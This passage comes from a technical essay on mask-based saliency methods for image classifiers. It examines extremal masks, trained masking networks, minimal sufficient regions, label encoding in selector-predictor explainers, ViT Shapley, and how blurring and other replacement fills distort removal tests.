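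The published code has the minus sign but uses different constants: exp(−2·max(0, z − 0.5)²), where z is the distance divided by 21 pixels. The smallest full-strength spot is then a disc about 46 pixels across at half height, or roughly 3% of the area of a 224×224-pixel image. The method can't isolate anything much smaller, such as a bird's eye in a wide shot.

### What grows as the area grows

Each search starts with the whole picture sharp and takes 1,600 steps, so searching at six area sizes takes 9,600 mask updates, compared with 300 in the standard 2017 search. In return, the masks show which parts of an object are included first as the sharp area grows. Masks that kept 5% of the picture sharp marked the fret board of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant, while those that kept 20% covered more of the object. In photographs with several impalas or spiders, larger masks included more of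 the animals.

Fong and colleagues also found that the 2017 masks always formed one connected blob, while the new ones could pick out separate objects. However, they ran the old method on GoogLeNet and the new one on VGG16, so some of the differences may come from the classifiers.

In one photograph of a porcupine, a sharp region covering about 15% of the picture got a higher "porcupine" logit than the whole picture. This result is a linear interpolation between those for 10% and 20%, since 15% wasn't tested. Blurring only the 20% region lowered the logit about as much as blurring the whole picture. The region therefore passes both a preservation test and a deletion test.

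As with the pickup truck's bumper, the blur may have raised the score by hiding evidence against the class or by adding a pattern to the image. *Extremal Contours* plots the average for randomly placed circles beside its own results, which makes such curves easier to interpret.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi then tested whether the score of the best mask rises with its area. They compared all areas below a* and found no exception in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence monotonically, meaning that more evidence doesn't lower the score.

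Comparing only areas below a* makes this test much easier to pass. If a* is 5% or 10%, there are fewer than two smaller areas to compare, so the image passes automatically. The supplement lists a* for 58 validation images, which shows how often this happens.

| a* | Images | Smaller areas tested | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 9 | 3 | 3 |
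| 60% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Twenty of the 58 images could not break the rule, and another 27 could break it only if the 10% mask scored lower than the 5% mask. If the whole validation set has similar proportions, the rule held for about 97.6% of the images that could have broken it. That is still a high rate, though most of those images were tested with very few comparisons.

The restriction also excludes the areas where the rule must fail. At an area of 100%, the score is that of the original image. So whenever a smaller region scores higher than the whole image, as with the porcupine, the score must drop at some point as the area grows beyond a*.

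Even a perfect result would apply only to the best mask of each size. The best larger mask need not contain the best smaller one, and it can avoid harmful patches as long as there are helpful or neutral ones to add. So the result is compatible with the earlier goldfish picture, in which uncovering one particular patch changed the label to "axolotl".

The same area loss works inside a network, where a mask can switch off whole channels (each the output of one filter). For a photograph of a Leonberger, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi found that 25 of the 528 channels in one GoogLeNet layer were enough to preserve the logit. To visualize the chosen channels, they generated images that strongly activate them. Averaging the masks over all images of a class also pointed to channels specific to that class, such as one for chickadees and one for African elephants.

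### Does no smaller mask suffice?

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi claim that a single extremal mask describes a whole family of perturbations, because no smaller mask reaches the threshold. This would make it a much stronger meta-predictor than the 2017 mask, because it would also predict that every smaller region fails. Confirming that prediction would take many runs of the classifier, whereas one run can confirm that the marked region suffices.

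The claim assumes that the search found the best mask for each area, but a gradient search can get stuck at a worse one. If that happens at 10%, the method reports 20% even though a sufficient 10% region exists. Running the search from several starting points is a partial check. *Extremal Contours* started its outline from nine points spread across an image and ended on the same object each time, but it warns that irregular shapes make poor local solutions more likely.

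The claim also holds only within the smooth family M, although the paper's formula covers every mask. *EXP-CAM* (2025), a later method for finding small sufficient regions, reports that penalising area alone often produces scattered speckles, and adds a smoothness term to prevent them. Some speckled masks may well suffice with a smaller area. Excluding them is sensible if they work through artifacts, but then the claim should be that no smaller *smooth* mask suffices.

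Testing only six areas also limits precision. A reported a* of 20% means that the 10% mask failed and the 20% mask succeeded, but no area in between was tested. The porcupine's reported a* is 20%, although its curve crosses the threshold near 15%. Testing a few areas between the last failure and the first success would narrow the range with little extra computation. a* is best read as an upper bound on the smallest area that suffices under blur, since the marked region has passed the test.

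### Several sufficient regions in one picture

Even if a* is correct, another region of the same size or slightly larger might do equally well. To find such alternatives, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each image into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the original probability when the rest are hidden. They call such a set a minimal sufficient explanation if no smaller set inside it meets this threshold.

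The beam search keeps up to 15 candidate regions at a time. It starts from the 15 patches that an existing heatmap ranks highest, tries 15 ways of adding a patch to each candidate, and keeps the 15 highest-scoring results, so each round takes up to 225 runs of the classifier. It stops extending a region once that region reaches the threshold. On average, the search took 28 seconds per picture, compared with 5 seconds for I-GOS.

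For VGGNet, 80% of the validation images had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, about 20% of the picture. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS led to a sufficient region that small in only about 50% of images. I-GOS also follows gradients, so this is some evidence that gradient-based searches miss small sufficient regions. However, its objective was deletion, so the result is weaker evidence of what an extremal preservation search would miss.

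The paper is less clear about how many images have several separate regions, because its figures conflict. One table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image and a most common value of 2. Another reports one region for 79% of images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%, which would put the average near 1.2. The second table supports the more cautious conclusion that about 18% of images have at least two. This is probably an underestimate, since the figure rose from 13% to 18% when the search kept 15 candidates instead of 3. The figure is 31% if regions may share one patch.

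Shitole and colleagues present the regions as a structured attention graph. Each sufficient region is at the top, and the branches below it show how the probability changes as patches disappear. In one example, VGGNet labels a seashore photograph "shopping cart" because of a fence. The probability of that label is above 83% when the fence and its reflection are visible, and 52% when only the fence is. The reflection alone is not enough.

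They tested these graphs as the meta-predictor account suggests, by asking people to predict the classifier's output. Sixty students each saw ten pictures and chose which of two partly covered versions would get the higher score. Students with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS heatmaps, 5.3 for Grad-CAM, and an expected 5 for guessing. The graph has an advantage in this test because it displays measured scores for other covered versions of the same picture, but that is also a reason to prefer it when the aim is prediction.

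Later methods keep the idea but change the units and the threshold. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same 90% rule and beam search to superpixels, blurring the rest of the picture. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses sets of pixels that preserve the label, and cautions that the classifier's confidence on such a set can be very low. It also notes that finding exact minimal sets is intractable, so its results are only approximately minimal.

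"Minimal" in this literature is a weaker condition than "smallest". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls a sufficient set of pixels minimal if no strict subset suffices. Suppose patch A preserves the label by itself, while patches B and C preserve it only together. The pair B and C is then minimal, even though A is smaller. Checking that a region of ten patches is minimal takes at most 1,022 classifier runs, one for each smaller non-empty set inside it, while checking that no set of nine patches suffices in a 49-patch image would take about 2 billion.

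*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adds complete explanations, which are regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Like the combined iGOS++ mask, a complete region that covers two places, A and B, can't show whether either is enough on its own or the classifier needs both. A list of minimal sufficient regions can show this, because it contains A and B as separate entries if either is enough and only the pair if the classifier needs both.

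## Training a second network to produce the masks

The searches described so far start from scratch for every picture. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) do the searching once, while training a second network to produce the masks. This masking network takes any picture and a class and outputs a mask in a single pass. It handles more than a hundred 224-pixel images per second on a standard graphics card. Qi and colleagues timed the 2017 search at 14.7 seconds per image on ResNet-50, so the masking network is over a thousand times faster, ignoring hardware differences.

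Training a masking network saves computation overall only if the network is used on a large number of images. Dabkowski and Gal trained on 250,000 photographs and needed a separate masking network for each classifier. Each training image takes up to two runs of the classifier, so one pass over the set takes up to 500,000 runs, about the same as 1,700 searches of 300 steps each.

Dabkowski and Gal also expected a masking network to produce better masks. A search on a single picture can exploit that picture's quirks, so it needs a strong smoothness penalty, which makes the masks blurry. A masking network has to find patterns that work on many pictures. Dabkowski and Gal accept that it could still learn to produce artifact masks, but they think this is hard in practice.

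The masking network is a U-Net, which shrinks a picture to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid again, adding back finer features at each step. The shrinking half is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and its weights stay frozen. At each cell of the coarse grid, the network multiplies the features X by σ(X·C), where C is a learned list of numbers for the requested class and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This scales the features toward zero in cells that don't match the class, and the enlarging half sharpens what is left.

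After training, the masking network works without the classifier. Its mask for a new picture is therefore a prediction, in the sense of the meta-predictor account, that the classifier's score will stay high if only the marked region is kept and drop sharply if that region is removed. We can check this by running the classifier twice, once for each case. The check matters because the frozen ResNet-50 features are good enough to recognise the object whether or not the classifier relies on it.

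### The four terms of the objective

For a picture x and class c, training minimises

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·A(m) − ln f_c(Φ(x; m)) + λ₃·f_c(Φ(x; 1 − m))^λ₄

TV(m) is the total-variation penalty from the 2017 search, computed here with squared differences, and A(m) is the average mask value. The third term is a preservation objective, and the fourth is a deletion objective. On ImageNet the weights were λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3.

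Because of the exponent λ₄, lowering an already low probability still reduces the fourth term substantially. Going from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it by 0.94, compared with only 0.05 if the exponent were 1.

Dabkowski and Gal wanted both preservation and deletion because either alone can be uninformative. In a photograph of several seals, the preservation region contained little more than parts of one whiskered face. The classifier was still over 90% confident, though a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The deletion region was much larger, since it had to cover all the seals.

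During training, the replacement is either a copy of the picture blurred with σ = 10 or a random colour with Gaussian noise, chosen at random with equal probability. This prevents the network from tailoring its masks to one kind of replacement. The random colour also works on smooth scenes such as seashores, where blurring removes little.

At first, Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class, and the network learned to ignore it and mark the main object. They fixed this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and applying only the size penalty in those cases. An empty mask is the best output for a wrong class, so the network has to use the class it is given.

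This fix has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Because the classifier isn't used in the wrong-class steps, the network learns which objects are present rather than which ones the classifier detects. ResNet-50 detected a cow in the earlier photograph of sheep. A masking network trained this way would tend to output an empty mask for "cow" because the picture contains no cow, so the user would learn nothing about the mistake.

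### Finding objects and cropping to them

Dabkowski and Gal tested their masks mainly by how well they locate objects. They drew the smallest box containing everything above 0.5 in the mask, and counted an error unless the area it shared with a true object box was more than half of the two boxes' combined area. The error rate was 36.7% for ResNet-50, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 39.8% for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. The 2017 search had an error rate of 43.1% on GoogLeNet, and a fixed box covering the central half of every picture had an error rate of 46.3%. A network trained on hand-drawn boxes did only slightly better than the masks, at 34.3%.

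These are good results for locating objects, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness, for the reasons given earlier about the car and the road. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also looked very similar. The two classifiers may rely on the same regions, or the similarity may arise because both masking networks start from the same frozen features. Running each classifier on the other's masks would help distinguish these explanations. If the masks are specific to a classifier, its score should respond more strongly to its own masks than to the other's.

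They also proposed a score that involves no replacement and so leaves less room for artifacts. It cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the marked region, enlarges it to the classifier's input size and runs the classifier on it:

s = ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(p)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the picture, p is the probability of the class, and a lower score is better. Halving the area lowers the score as much as doubling the probability does. On GoogLeNet, the masks scored 0.318, close to the 0.284 of the true object boxes. Excluding contrastive methods, the best other heatmap was excitation backpropagation, which scored 0.415. The central box scored 0.645 and the whole picture 1.366.

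A rectangle suits a single compact object. If the evidence lies in two opposite corners, the rectangle covers nearly the whole picture, however precise the mask. A region chosen without using the classifier can also score well. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) applied the score to ResNet-50 in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. A fixed mask over the central half of every picture scored −0.09, better than nearly all the masking networks they trained for the comparison.

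### Which ingredients help

Phang and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and compared localisation errors on 50,000 held-out photographs. Their masking network takes as input features from inside the classifier it is meant to explain, which was always a ResNet-50. It is not given a class, although training uses the correct label to judge the masks.

Combining preservation with deletion helped most when the classifier was fixed. The best single objective had an error of 39.7%, and the best combination had 35.7%. The deletion half of that combination maximised the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when every class is equally probable. Minimising the probability of the correct class instead gave an error of 38.0%. A plausible reason is that a mask can lower one class's probability by adding a pattern that resembles another class, as a patch over the Pomeranian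 might have resembled a tennis ball. Such a mask leaves the classifier confident, so the entropy of its output stays low.

The masking network did about as well with the last two of the classifier's five blocks of layers as input (36.1% error) as with all five. With only the first block, the error was 48.2%.

They also compared replacements for the masked region, including two networks that fill in missing parts of a picture. The columns give the localisation error for a fixed classifier and for classifiers that keep training alongside the masking network.

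| Replacement | Fixed classifier | Classifiers that keep training |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| Contextual Attention GAN (generated) | 39.4% | 33.6% |
| DFNet (generated) | 39.6% | 38.7% |

Neither blur nor generated content improved on zeros. The table only measures how well the masks locate objects, so it doesn't show whether zeros remove content better. DFNet had the worst errors here but improved the crop score. Phang and colleagues suggest that a realistic replacement matters less for classifiers that keep training, because they get used to unnatural pictures.

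The most surprising result is how little data the network needed. Training on ten photographs from each of the 1,000 classes gave an error of 38.5%. Using all the data for the same number of steps lowered the error by only 0.7 points, and full training lowered it to 35.8%. The variety of classes mattered more than the number of photographs, since ten photographs from every class (10,000 in total) worked better than 125 from each of 100 classes (12,500 in total).

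That means masking networks can be trained with less data than Dabkowski and Gal used. It also suggests that the classifier's last layers already separate objects from backgrounds, and that a simple network (Phang and colleagues describe theirs as having two layers) only has to extract this separation. If so, a method can easily achieve a low localisation error without revealing much about how the classifier reaches its decision. Phang and colleagues conclude that both the methods and the metrics need rethinking.

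### Masks for every possible classifier

Masking networks trained against many classifiers produced the lowest errors. Phang and colleagues take this training method from Konrad Zolna and two co-authors. The classifier continues to train on masked pictures, and the masking network trains against a pool of 30 past versions of the classifier. A pattern that fools one version may not fool the next, so masks that rely on such patterns become less useful.

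However, the masks no longer describe a single classifier. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "chocolate sauce" because of the spoon. The masking network learns to hide the spoon, and the classifier, now trained on pictures with the spoon hidden, learns to use the jar. The masking network then has to hide the jar too. Eventually, the mask covers everything that some classifier could use, including the jar, which the original classifier did not use.

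With the last two blocks of layers as input, the masks were larger for the pool, with an average value of 0.46 compared with 0.38 for the fixed classifier. Phang and colleagues warn that masks trained on a pool may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. Their lower localisation error fits this reading, since a mask that covers all the useful evidence in a picture will often cover the whole object. The pool's masks are the better choice for finding objects without hand-drawn boxes, but not for explaining why one classifier made a particular decision.

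### A code in the shape of the mask

A masking network can also do well without finding any evidence, for example by learning where objects usually are. A simple check is to swap masks between two pictures of the same class. If the classifier's score changes as much with the borrowed mask as with the picture's own, the mask reflects a typical location rather than the content of that picture.

Another way is to put the answer into the mask itself. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, study methods that train two networks together. A selector looks at the whole picture and chooses which pixels to show, and a predictor has to name the class from what is shown. A penalty keeps the number of pixels small. The intention is that the selector will pick the most informative pixels, but there is an easier solution:

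1. The selector classifies the picture itself.
2. It shows one pixel, whose position stands for the class. For handwritten digits, the first pixel could mean "0", the second "1", and so on.
3. The predictor learns the code and names the class from the position, whatever the pixel's value.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the picture determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under this objective never shows more than one pixel. The size penalty, meant to keep explanations simple, favors masks that encode the class in the position of that pixel. Masks can also encode uncertainty. A 28 by 28 picture has 307,721 masks that show at most two pixels, and each could stand for a different set of class probabilities.

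They found this behaviour in a published method, L2X. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. To detect the encoding, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures in which each pixel was visible with probability one half. Because these masks were random, their shape carried no information about the digit, and the evaluator could learn only from the values of the visible pixels.

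Their remedy, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on random masks, so the selector has to produce masks that work for a predictor that hasn't learned any code. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the two networks together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
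| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison with BASE-X is the most convincing part because it suggests that joint training causes the problem. BASE-X showed few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, so a nearly empty image is itself a code for those digits. INVASE failed differently, by showing much the same pixels for every digit, much like a mask that has only learned where objects usually appear.

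The exact figures are less reliable. With 784 pixels, a random mask nearly always shows between 350 and 434 of them, so EVAL-X was almost never trained on a picture with one visible pixel. Its 11.4% score may be partly due to the unfamiliar input, although one pixel clearly can't identify a digit 96% of the time. REAL-X also has an advantage because its selector was trained against a predictor built like the evaluator.

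The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and guessing would score about 50% because the classes were roughly balanced. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, while the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. The rankings are evidence that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, but they don't measure faithfulness.

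Joint training can also lead the selector to leave out an input that decides which other inputs matter. In one artificial dataset, the sign of an eleventh number determined whether the label depended on the first two numbers or on the next four. The selector can omit the eleventh number because the predictor can infer that number's sign from the fact that the first two are shown. Across three such datasets, REAL-X always selected the deciding number, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

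The same objection does not apply to Dabkowski and Gal's method, because their classifier is frozen and never learns to read a code. The shape of a mask can only affect it as an artifact. Jethani and colleagues instead criticise the method because the frozen classifier has to classify partly replaced pictures unlike those it trained on. The classifiers that keep training in Phang and colleagues' experiments are more open to the first objection, because they learn from masked pictures and could come to recognise the masks' shapes. Sampling from 30 past versions should make it harder for a stable code to form, but only a test with random masks would show whether one had formed.

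### Signalling through real content

Random masks stop a predictor from reading the shape of a selection, but a selector can still signal through its choice of genuine content. For example, a selector that classifies a mixed film review as positive can show only the word "great". Any fair evaluator will then answer "positive", although the full review was less clear. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports that two simple schemes for encoding the label get optimal scores from EVAL-X, the check designed to catch encoding. That work used text, but the argument above doesn't depend on the input being text. *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, 2024) proves that EVAL-X and two other scores don't reliably rank explanations that avoid encoding above those that use it, and introduces a new score, STRIPE-X,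 that does.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that the problem extends to any explanation computed for a chosen class. In their example, a model predicts a 55% chance of readmission from a patient's full hospital note, which includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation for "readmission" that leaves out "denies" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

Like the preservation objective of the 2017 search, Dabkowski and Gal's third term rewards this. It is −ln 0.55 = 0.60 for a mask that keeps the original probability and −ln 0.80 = 0.22 for one that inflates it. Jethani and colleagues recommend comparing all the class probabilities before and after masking, with a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

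D = Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the probability of class k on the full input and q_k is its probability on the masked input. With two classes, D is 0 if the mask keeps one class's probability at 0.55 and 0.16 if the mask raises it to 0.80. Training would now favor the first mask. REAL-X already comes close to this, since its selector has to predict the label without receiving it as input.

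In a removal test on one classifier, anyone using a masking network can easily record the classifier's score on both the intact picture and the preserved region. A higher score on the preserved region is a sign that the mask has hidden evidence against the class.

### Trained explainers for vision transformers

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, train an explainer that outputs a number for each of a picture's 196 patches instead of a mask. Their method, ViT Shapley, removes a patch by setting its mixing weight to zero in every layer, so that the vision transformer ignores it. This avoids having to fill the patch with grey, blur or generated content.

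An ordinary transformer's predictions began to drift when more than about a quarter of the patches were missing. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier on random sets of patches, so that its output with some patches missing stays close to the original classifier's output on the full picture. Unlike EVAL-X, they draw the number of visible patches evenly from 0 to 196, so the copy sees nearly empty pictures as often as nearly full ones.

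The explainer then learns to predict the copy's scores. For a random set S of visible patches, it minimises

(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i)²

where v(S) is the class probability with only S visible, v(∅) is the probability with nothing visible, and φ_i is the explainer's number for patch i. If v(∅) is 0.1 and two patches have values of 0.3 and 0.2, the explainer predicts a probability of 0.6 when only those two are visible. The random sets follow a distribution for which the best possible φ_i are the Shapley values. This is a meta-predictor in nearly the original sense, because it makes a prediction for every set of patches and training scores it on how wrong those predictions are.

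The explainer also gains nothing by encoding information for the classifier in the pattern of its outputs, because it never chooses which patches the classifier sees during training. It could still fall back on typical locations if it trained badly, but its prediction errors would then be large. Covert and colleagues prove that the training loss limits how far the outputs can be from the true Shapley values. By their estimate, one pass of the explainer is as accurate as about 120,000 runs of the classifier with KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method.

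They tested it with the same kind of deletion score as RISE and I-GOS, where lower is better. It scored 0.691 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and 0.307 on X-rays of bones and joints. The best of ten other methods scored 0.779 and 0.537, and random order scored 0.951 and 0.847. These tests favour the explainer because they used the fine-tuned copy on which it had trained.

Covert and colleagues also repeated the deletion test with a separate evaluator trained on partly hidden pictures, and ViT Shapley again did best. When they instead retrained a classifier on the pictures left after deletion, several other methods did better. They attribute this to the classifier inferring the class from the positions of the deleted patches. When they retrained without position information, ViT Shapley again did best with few patches missing.

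The explanation describes the fine-tuned copy. How closely the copy matches the original classifier on full pictures depends on the fine-tuning. If the original is the one in use, its owner can test whether the explanation also applies to it by deleting the top-ranked patches from a sample of pictures and running both networks. If their scores fall by different amounts, the explanation applies only to the copy.

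## What blurring removes and what it leaves in place

A removal test on an unmodified classifier, unlike ViT Shapley, has to fill the hidden region, so the change in score depends on both the filling and the content it covers.

### No credit for content that matches its replacement

The dependence is easiest to see if the target score is a weighted sum of pixel values:

f(x) = c + Σ_u w(u)·x(u)

Here w(u) is the weight of pixel u and c is a constant. Let x′ be the same image with the region R replaced by content b. The terms outside R cancel, so the drop in score is

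f(x) − f(x′) = Σ_{u∈R} w(u)·(x(u) − b(u))

Replacing a pixel with an identical value doesn't change the score, however large the pixel's weight. Suppose an elephant covers 2,000 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.52 and a weight of 0.01. A grey patch with a brightness of 0.5 lowers the score by 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.4, so someone who tried only grey would conclude that the elephant hardly matters. A black patch lowers the score by 10.4. A white patch raises it by 9.6, which would lead someone who tried only white to conclude that the elephant counts against the class.

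Real classifiers aren't linear, but if a region is identical to its replacement, the score still can't change, because the edited image is the same as the original.

Filling a region with its own average colour can completely hide the region's effect on the score. The differences x(u) − b(u) add up to zero, so a linear score with equal weights across the region doesn't change. LIME's image code fills superpixels this way by default. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared this default with seven other colour rules, including black and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels, on a photograph of a band-aid. None of the eight maps ranked the band-aid as the most important region. They suggest that LIME works poorly when the replacement colour resembles the region, or when the outline of the filled region reveals what was there.

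Integrated gradients, the technique behind I-GOS, has the same weakness. It multiplies each pixel's difference from a replacement image by the average slope of the score between the two images. For a linear score, this again gives w(u)·(x(u) − b(u)). *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that with a black replacement image, the black parts of a killer whale stay unmarked. In the paper's medical example, a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets no credit for a prediction of high risk if the replacement value is also 0, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

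Even if the classifier gives a replacement a neutral score, the explanation still depends on which neutral replacement is used. Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.8, 0.8), and the classifier's score is their sum. The replacements (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) both score 1.0, so if 1.0 is the neutral score, both are neutral. But each gives all the credit to the one pixel it changes, which is the first pixel in one case and the second in the other. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes that different neutral replacements can also lead to very different maps in practice.

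### How much contrast survives a blur

A blurred copy is close to the original wherever the picture changes slowly. To see how slowly, take stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a cosine wave with period P, the distance from one bright stripe to the next. Blurring keeps the stripes where they are and multiplies their contrast by

∫ g_σ(d)·cos(2πd/P) dd = exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

where g_σ(d) is the Gaussian weight at distance d. The table shows the share of contrast that survives.

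| Period of the pattern | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50 pixels | 82% | 45% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 100 pixels | 95% | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 200 pixels | 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% |

The fraction of a pattern's contrast that survives blurring depends only on the ratio of its period P to the blur width σ. Half the contrast survives when P is about 5.3 times σ, so at the standard σ of 10 pixels, that period is 53 pixels. Reducing a pattern with a 100-pixel period to 1% of its contrast would take a σ of about 48 pixels.

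Blurring removes the same percentage of a wave's contribution to the linear score as it removes of the wave itself. At σ = 10, this is 99% for a 20-pixel pattern and 18% for a 100-pixel pattern. Two patterns that contribute equally to the score can therefore produce score changes that differ by a factor of more than five in a blur test.

Single shapes survive blurring better than repeated ones because they have no neighbouring stripes to cancel them out. The centre of a disc with radius r keeps 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²) of its contrast with a plain background. At σ = 10 pixels, that is 39% for a disc 20 pixels across and 99% for one 60 pixels across.

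A blur test therefore works well for classifiers that rely on texture, such as print, fur or feathers, but it can miss the evidence used by those that rely on colour, layout or large shapes. Suppose one classifier recognises zebras by stripes with a period of 12 pixels, and another by a large pale body on yellow grass. Both depend entirely on the animal and its outline, but blurring the animal at σ = 10 would destroy the first classifier's evidence and leave most of the second's intact.

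This is why Dabkowski and Gal warn about blurring smooth scenes such as seashores and mountains. Sturmfels and colleagues add that a blurred replacement gives more importance to pixels that differ from their neighbours.

Measurements suggest that blurring a photograph can leave much of the evidence for its class in place. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) took 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and blurred each whole image at σ = 10. The average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes.

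This affects how to read some of the 2017 results. Fong and Vedaldi often report a drop as a share of the drop from blurring the whole image, as they did when choosing the starting disc. If a probability of 0.90 falls only to 0.50 when everything is blurred, blurring a region that achieves 99% of that drop leaves the probability at 0.504, and the classifier may still give the same label.

The choice of blur could also explain some of the difference between the drops measured for the spoon and the jar in the "chocolate sauce" picture. Blur destroys a spoon's thin, bright edges, but a jar of chocolate sauce is usually a large, evenly brown object that would keep most of its colour and shape. The spoon clearly matters, but testing both objects with a contrasting colour or a generated fill would give a fairer comparison.

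The blur width needed also depends on the size of the object in the picture. An object that appears twice as large needs twice the blur width to lose the same details. At a fixed σ of 10, a face that fills the frame can stay recognisable while a distant one turns into a smudge.

### Colour that leaks into the region

Blurred pixels near the edge of a region get part of their colour from outside it. For a pixel on a long, straight edge, half of the Gaussian's weight falls outside the region. With σ = 10 pixels, this share drops to 16% for a pixel 10 pixels inside the edge and 2% for one 20 pixels inside.

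Blurring a small region can replace most of its colour with colour from its surroundings. The centre of a round region with radius r takes exp(−r²/2σ²) of its colour from outside. With σ = 10 pixels, that is 61% for a region 20 pixels across and 1% for one 60 pixels across. The same blur can therefore nearly remove a small red traffic light against a grey sky by turning it mostly grey, while a large red ball stays red and is only softened.

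The leak can also add evidence. If the blurred region is a patch of white wall next to the red ball, red spreads over the wall, and a classifier that relies on colour may give "ball" a higher score. In a preservation test, a hidden object still leaves a coloured haze around its original position.

Averaging only the pixels that are still visible avoids both problems. The fill then doesn't depend on the hidden content, as Covert and colleagues require. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) includes such a fill in its comparison, giving each hidden pixel the average of the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window around it. This works for scattered hidden pixels, but in the middle of a large hole the window contains no visible pixels to average.

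### Why use blur at all

Fong and Vedaldi wanted deletions to look like something a camera could plausibly produce. Blur resembles poor focus, and many training photographs have out-of-focus areas, so a classifier is more likely to have been trained on blurred patches than on grey squares.

The blur in a deletion test only partly resembles the blur in ordinary photographs, because the test blurs the subject and leaves the background sharp, whereas photographers usually do the reverse. A diagram in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* places a blurred image inside the range of the training data and a black image outside it. That placement is plausible for an image blurred all over, but less plausible for one with only a blurred patch on its main subject.

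Blur also avoids the sharp outline that a patch of constant colour leaves, provided the mask has soft edges. It makes artifact masks harder to form and changes the picture less. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs with blur or grey and measured each result's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Blur scored 0.941 and grey 0.731.

That small change makes a large drop in score more informative. When the flute's probability fell sharply, its broad areas of light and colour were still there, so the network must have depended mainly on finer detail, unless it was responding to the blur itself. A small drop is much less informative, because the blur may not have removed the evidence the network was using.

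There is little direct evidence that blur gives better maps. In the pointing game, Fong and Vedaldi's blurred circles hit the right object 45.4% of the time, compared with 44.5% for their grey squares.

### Constant colours, noise and other images

Filling a region with a constant colour removes everything inside it except its outline, but the colour can add new evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which a classifier might take for grass and which could therefore raise the scores of animals often seen on grass, such as giraffes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which tests explanation methods on aerial and satellite images, lists the choice of replacement as a limitation of occlusion and gives a black patch as an example.

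Noise has no single colour, but this helps less than it might seem. For a linear score, the average drop over many draws of noise equals the drop for a constant patch with the noise's average colour:

E[w(u)·(x(u) − b(u))] = w(u)·(x(u) − E[b(u)])

Replacing a grey region with noise centred on grey gives the region no credit on average, even though each draw may change the score a lot. Real networks also respond to the noise's grain, which is itself a texture.

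Sturmfels and colleagues compared replacement images for integrated gradients on 1,000 photographs that an Inception V4 network classified correctly. They tried a constant image and the following alternatives:

- A blurred copy with σ = 20.
- The valid image that is furthest from the original, which turns every dark pixel white and every light one black.
- Uniform noise, or Gaussian noise centred on the original image.
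- Randomly chosen training images, with the results averaged.

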